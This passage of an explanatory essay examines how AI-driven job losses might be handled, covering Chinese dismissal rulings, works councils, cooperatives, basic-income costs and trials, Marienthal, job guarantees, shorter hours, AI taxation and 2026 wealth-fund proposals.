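A Hangzhou technology worker named Zhou won a similar case in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that his employer automated his job and fired him when he refused a demotion. The company had offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The court held that the company was neither downsizing nor in difficulty, and that continuing his contract was still possible.

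In June a Guangzhou court published its decision on a graphic designer named Wei, whose employer had paid him 41,000 yuan (about $6,000) when AI took over his work. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that the court awarded him another 35,000 yuan. The judge wrote that employers "cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees" and should offer other work or training first.

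The rulings do not stop a company from using AI to do someone's job. Ordinary severance in China is roughly one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal usually costs double unless the worker gets the job back. Suppose a company illegally dismisses someone after four years and replaces them with AI that costs a tenth as much:

extra compensation = 4 months' pay

saving = 0.9 months' pay per month

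time to recover the extra cost = 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.4 months

A company that expects to use the AI for years would still save money after paying the penalty. The penalty matters more if the worker has been there for decades or the AI costs only slightly less than they do.

Enforcement is another weakness. Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told Michigan Public that Chinese law is somewhat more protective than German law. But Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, said the state lacks "the capacity or, frankly, the interest" to enforce the law rigorously. The published cases also involve workers who complained and won, so they are poor evidence of how often companies dismiss people because of AI.

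The rulings do not help people who have not been hired yet. Nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 could not find a job in June 2026. AI may have contributed, but the economy was weak and many graduates were competing for few jobs.

### Companies that workers own

Worker-owned companies offer a more direct test of whether owners are the problem, because the workers are also the owners who would gain from replacing workers. The members of the worker-owned office in the earlier example could keep everyone on by sharing the work, but they would have to accept lower pay once a rival cut its prices.

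Real cooperatives seem to behave somewhat like this. John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi compared Italian cooperatives with conventional companies between 1982 and 1994 and found that cooperatives had steadier employment, but their wages were about 14% lower and varied more from year to year. People who join cooperatives may care more about security than pay, so ownership may not explain the whole difference. The study also covers ordinary changes in business, not the introduction of a machine that could do most of the members' work.

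Giving workers some control without full ownership may also help. Findeisen and colleagues cite research by Simon Jäger and others, which found that giving workers seats on German company boards could increase investment in equipment. This is evidence against the fear that workers would use such control to block new machines.

### How far this supports Hinton

Hinton's claim that companies replace workers because it is profitable fits most of this evidence. The Chinese employers went to court to defend replacing workers, and Hollywood's unions thought the threat was serious enough to bargain over. But the profit motive can also protect workers. When replacements were scarce, German employers kept staff even without pressure from a works council, because losing them would have been expensive.

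There is less evidence on Hinton's claim that owners receive the gains. Works councils helped workers keep their jobs and avoid pay cuts, but mostly did not win them higher wages, even though productivity grew. Strong employee representation may therefore prevent some of the harm without giving workers much of the benefit, though taxes could still redistribute the gains.

Hinton's claim that the harm depends on how society is organised is partly right. Works councils probably changed what happened to some German factory workers, and union contracts restrict what Hollywood studios can do with AI. Both examples come from capitalist countries, so they support better rules, which Hinton also wants, more than they support blaming "the capitalist system" as a whole. They also give little reason to think that such rules could prevent mass unemployment if AI became able to do most work. These rules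 have mainly helped people who already had jobs, and they worked best when employers had other work for them.

Competition between countries also limits what one government can do. If a law forced companies to keep call-centre staff, the companies' costs would rise, and they could move the work abroad or lose customers to foreign rivals. Findeisen and colleagues note that plants adopting robots often take business from competitors, so a country that kept new machines out could lose jobs anyway. Hospitals and schools face less of this pressure because they have to operate near the people they serve.

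Governments that want to lead in AI have a further reason to avoid restricting companies that use it. Friedman told Michigan Public that China can't set out to dominate the industry and then object when companies use its products to replace workers. The United States is in a similar position. Rules that make companies more productive, as works councils may do, are easier for one country to adopt alone than rules that only make replacing workers more expensive.

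## Whether a basic income would answer the problem

Hinton supports a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test, but he doubts it would be enough. Ma wrote that he had "dismissed" Sam Altman's proposal for one, but the only objection Ma quotes is that it "won't deal with human dignity". In The Singju Post's transcript from three months earlier, Hinton calls it "a good start" that "stops people starving". According to a May 2024 TechSpot report, he told the BBC that he had advised the British government that a UBI was a good idea. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) lists him among its supporters.

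Hinton therefore describes two problems. People who lose their jobs need money, and many also lose their standing, in their own eyes or other people's. Amodei makes the same distinction in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He considers meaning and purpose the more important problem, but thinks policy can do little about it except buy time.

### What it would cost

Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost:

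270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year

That is about 62% of the $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year, or 73% of American companies' profits at their late-2026 rate. The government could cut some existing benefits in exchange, but a retired worker typically gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security and would lose half of that if a basic income replaced it.

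The gross cost makes the policy look less affordable than it is, because many people would pay the money back in tax. A 10% tax on all national income, about $33 trillion, would cover the gross cost. Someone with no other income would gain $12,000, someone earning $40,000 would gain $8,000, and someone earning $120,000 would break even. The real rate would have to be higher, since national income includes depreciation and other amounts that are hard to tax.

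A more serious weakness is that $12,000 replaces only 30% of a $40,000 salary. It would keep a displaced clerk from starving, but she would still be much poorer. Helping only the people who lose work costs far less, even if mass unemployment adds 10 million Americans to those already looking for jobs:

| Policy | Recipients | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 270 million | $3.24 trillion |
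| $1,000 a month for the additional unemployed | 10 million | $120 billion |
| $40,000 a year for the additional unemployed | 10 million | $400 billion |
| Guaranteed jobs at $40,000, plus $10,000 each for supervision and materials | 10 million | $500 billion |

The cheaper policies have their own drawbacks. If people lose the payment when they find work, they have less reason to take a low-paid job. Officials may also have to decide who lost a job because of AI, and a scheme for dismissed workers would leave out graduates who never found a job. A basic income avoids these problems by paying everyone.

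Mass unemployment would also reduce the taxes that would pay for a basic income. If workers receive 50% of national income and pay 25% of that share in tax, the government collects 12.5% of national income from them. If their share falls to 20% and the tax rate stays the same, it collects 5%. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore expect governments to need other sources of revenue just as more people need help.

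AI might eventually produce enough profit to pay for a basic income at existing tax rates. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) estimates that AI would have to be about five to six times as productive as existing automation to finance payments worth 11% of GDP, slightly more than the $3.24 trillion discussed here. Nayebi assumes that no new jobs appear. In the model, competition between AI companies makes a basic income harder to fund because customers receive more of the gains, leaving less profit to tax.

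### What the cash trials found

The largest recent American trial gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, starting in November 2020, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois, and had low household incomes, averaging $29,900. OpenAI, which Altman runs, provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through the research group OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Research grants paid for the design and analysis.

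*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found that people receiving the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and the share working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower. For every extra dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less. A household with an extra $11,400 a year (the difference between the two payments) therefore earned about $3,200 less, but its total income was still about $8,200 higher.

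Participants mostly used the free time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in their job quality and no significant increase in new businesses or completed degrees. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped cash would help people retrain, though the estimated effects on education were larger for younger participants.

Recipients' wellbeing improved in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for stress and food security. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more, but their physical health didn't improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year. The money was still valuable because it let them buy more and choose how to spend their time.

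In 2017 and 2018, Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as the basic unemployment benefit, and let them keep it if they found work. Most recipients were not much richer while unemployed, but they no longer had to show officials that they were looking for a job. In the second year they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. A new rule pressuring other unemployed people to find work took effect that year, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

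Finnish recipients also rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group. Only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, which weakens this evidence. If the result is right, freedom from conditions may matter to unemployed people as much as extra money does.

### When work is scarce for everyone

Both trials tested whether people would work less. That is a sensible worry when employers need staff, but it matters much less when jobs are scarce. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs and a basic income leads four of them to stop working or looking, employers can still fill all 90 jobs. Six people are unemployed instead of ten, and the economy produces as much as before.

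The American participants also knew that the payments would end after three years, so giving up a career would have been a bad idea. A permanent income might lead people to work much less, or make them feel more secure. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported in 2020 that Swedish lottery winners, who can keep their money for life, were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade after winning.

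A payment to a few people doesn't change prices, wages or taxes, but a universal one could. Landlords might raise rents if they knew every tenant had another $1,000 a month, and somebody would have to pay the tax. But a universal payment could also create jobs by giving people more to spend. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) relays the futurist Martin Ford's argument that customers will need money from another source if wages no longer give them enough to spend.

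Alaska offers some evidence on a permanent payment to a whole population. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund of oil revenue, $1,606 each in 2019. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce total employment, though more people worked part-time. They suggest that recipients' spending created jobs. But the payment is less than a seventh of $12,000, and Alaskans can still find work.

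### Marienthal

The classic evidence for Hinton's point about dignity comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929–30. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied it soon afterwards, when about three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in work. They read diaries, visited homes and timed how fast people walked down the main street. People had far more free time but did less with it. Clubs lost members, and library loans fell by about half even though the library had stopped charging for them.

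Women's days changed less, because they still had housework to do and children to look after. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, company, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. A basic income provides none of these, although people can find some of them elsewhere.

Marienthal was also desperately poor. Relief payments were a small fraction of the old wages and eventually ran out, so the study cannot separate the effect of having no work from that of having no money.

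In 2020 Austria's public employment service returned to the same town and offered a paid job to everyone who had been unemployed for more than a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly divided 62 people into a group that started in October and one that started the following February. By February, the people already working had more income and security. They also had more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense that others valued them. Their physical health had not changed. The jobs paid more than unemployment benefits, so money may again explain some of the improvement.

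An experiment in Bangladesh separated the effects of work from those of money much better. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues offered some Rohingya refugees a simple survey job and gave others the same pay for doing nothing. The job improved people's mental wellbeing, while the money alone had no measurable effect. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to go on working for free. This strongly supports Hinton's view, but refugees in the camps had very little else to do, and people with money, freedom and friends nearby might miss a job less.

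### Why retirement is different

Many retired people are content, which suggests that not having a job doesn't always damage people's dignity. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German survey and found that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although they had no job before or after. The satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little.

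The unemployed Germans probably felt better because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. In 2003, Andrew Clark similarly found in British data that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were also unemployed. If AI put most people out of work and everyone received an income, the shame might fade. Hinton's claim that many people's dignity is "tied up with their job" may then stop being true within a couple of generations.

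Marienthal is a reason not to rely on the comparison with retired people. Nearly everyone there was unemployed, and the villagers became apathetic rather than relaxed, though poverty may have been the main reason. Retired people have also usually finished a career, often one they are proud of, and knew for years that it would end. A 22-year-old who has never had a job has no career to look back on, and a basic income would not help her decide what to do for the next forty years.

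### Guaranteed jobs and shorter hours

A job guarantee addresses both income and standing. As the table above shows, it could cost much less than a universal payment, since only people who want a job would take one. The difficulty is finding enough useful work. Marienthal's programme had to find work for a few dozen people, whereas mass unemployment in the United States would put about 10 million more people out of work. Many could help care for old people, but others would be unsuited to it, and a pointless job might do little for anybody's dignity. If AI could do all the work better, a guaranteed job would amount to a basic income paid only to people who turned up for work.

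Shorter hours would spread the remaining work. In the earlier example, AI cut the number of jobs from 95 to 84 in a labour force of 100. If the 84 people worked 40 hours a week, the same work would provide:

84 × 40 ÷ 32 = 105 jobs of 32 hours

A four-day week could employ everybody only if displaced workers could do the work that others gave up, and displaced paralegals can't take over one day a week from electricians. If people keep their full weekly pay, each hour also costs the employer 25% more, which adds a reason to use AI. Jennifer Hunt studied cuts in standard hours in West German industry between 1984 and 1994 and found that hourly wages rose to compensate and employment did not grow. Shorter hours are easier to defend as a way of giving workers some of the gains from AI than as a way of creating jobs.

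### Owning the machines

Another approach is to give people a share of the capital that produces the income. Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control they give citizens. With a basic income, people depend on the government to keep taxing the owners and sending the payments. With a public wealth fund, the government holds shares itself, so it can vote on company decisions and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Under "universal basic capital", people own the shares directly, so they could sell them and end up with nothing unless the law prevented it.

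Control matters because workers who lose their jobs may also lose political power, since a strike works only if employers need the strikers. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* argues that by the time a country needs a basic income, the people who control AI may be too powerful to tax. Trammell and Ho mention an extreme safeguard in which citizens would own machines they could physically switch off, much as workers can withdraw their labour.

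They also give a good reason to think this is too pessimistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labour employers don't value much, especially the elderly. But today's pensioners were once workers, and most taxpayers expect to become pensioners. Owners of AI companies would have no such reason to identify with people who live on a basic income.

### Taxing AI

Korinek and Lockwood warn against taxing computing power or robots too early, because this would discourage useful investment. They would rather tax AI services when consumers buy them and exempt purchases by businesses, much as value-added tax does. Taxing only the profits above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile would also do little damage, though it is hard to tell how much of a profit is above that level.

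A consumption tax reaches people who live on wealth as well as wages. At 25%, it takes a fifth of whatever someone spends:

0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%

Owners pay a consumption tax only when they spend, however, and very rich people spend a small part of what they have. The tax would fail altogether if autonomous AI systems came to own most of the economy and bought little that people consume. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a growing resource, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%.

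This advice is about raising money, but Korinek and Lockwood accept that an early tax on robots could also protect jobs by steering technology in the way Korinek and Stiglitz recommend.

### Proposals in 2026

Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that in May he favoured a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of computing power. That share might be worth very little if computing became very cheap. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" and an end to poverty, but has not shown how a government would pay for it.

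OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund in April, along with higher taxes on capital gains and on companies' earnings from AI, according to The Decoder. It also suggested trials of a four-day week at full pay. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "early and exploratory", so nobody can yet check whether the fund would be large enough to matter.

Zuckerman (2026) objects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want public investment as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and failure to make a profit. A government whose citizens depended on AI dividends would lose money by regulating the companies strictly. This incentive would weaken the remedy Hinton prefers.

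The most ambitious bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, paid in shares (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, June 2026). A 5% annual dividend on the $7 trillion fund would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 a year for each American. At the same rate of return, paying every adult $1,000 a month would take a fund of about $65 trillion.

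Even the smaller payment is uncertain, because OpenAI and Anthropic have yet to make a net profit from which to pay dividends. The fund would also bear half of any fall in the companies' value, since it would own half the shares, although Sanders's office says that companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses.

Investors might also doubt that the tax would happen only once. Korinek and Lockwood explain that an unexpected tax on existing capital does not discourage investment already made, but that such taxes are impractical because fear of another one discourages future investment. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* objects to the power of the fund's managers, who could use its votes to block company decisions. Sanders regards that power as a main purpose of the bill.

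Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, recommends different measures for different levels of unemployment. At around 5%, the government would subsidise retraining, insure workers against pay cuts and reward companies that keep their staff. At 10%, it would mainly expand unemployment insurance. Anthropic suggests a basic income or a wealth fund only for unprecedented levels, and it admits to being least certain about that case. Amodei would pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains.

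The plan depends on the unemployment rate, which is risky because the rate can fall without more people finding jobs, as it did in 2026. Anthropic says governments should also watch labor force participation and pay, but a government that waited for the rate to reach 10% could still act too late.

British politicians have discussed similar ideas without adopting any. According to Eastern Eye, the investment minister Jason Stockwood said people in government were "definitely talking about" a basic income, though it was not official policy. Andy Burnham supported the idea before he became prime minister, as Big Issue's *Could Andy Burnham introduce a universal basic income?* noted. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would help pay for AI infrastructure and share the returns. A British fund could invest in data centres at home, but much of the profit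 from AI goes to American companies, which Britain would find harder to tax or control.
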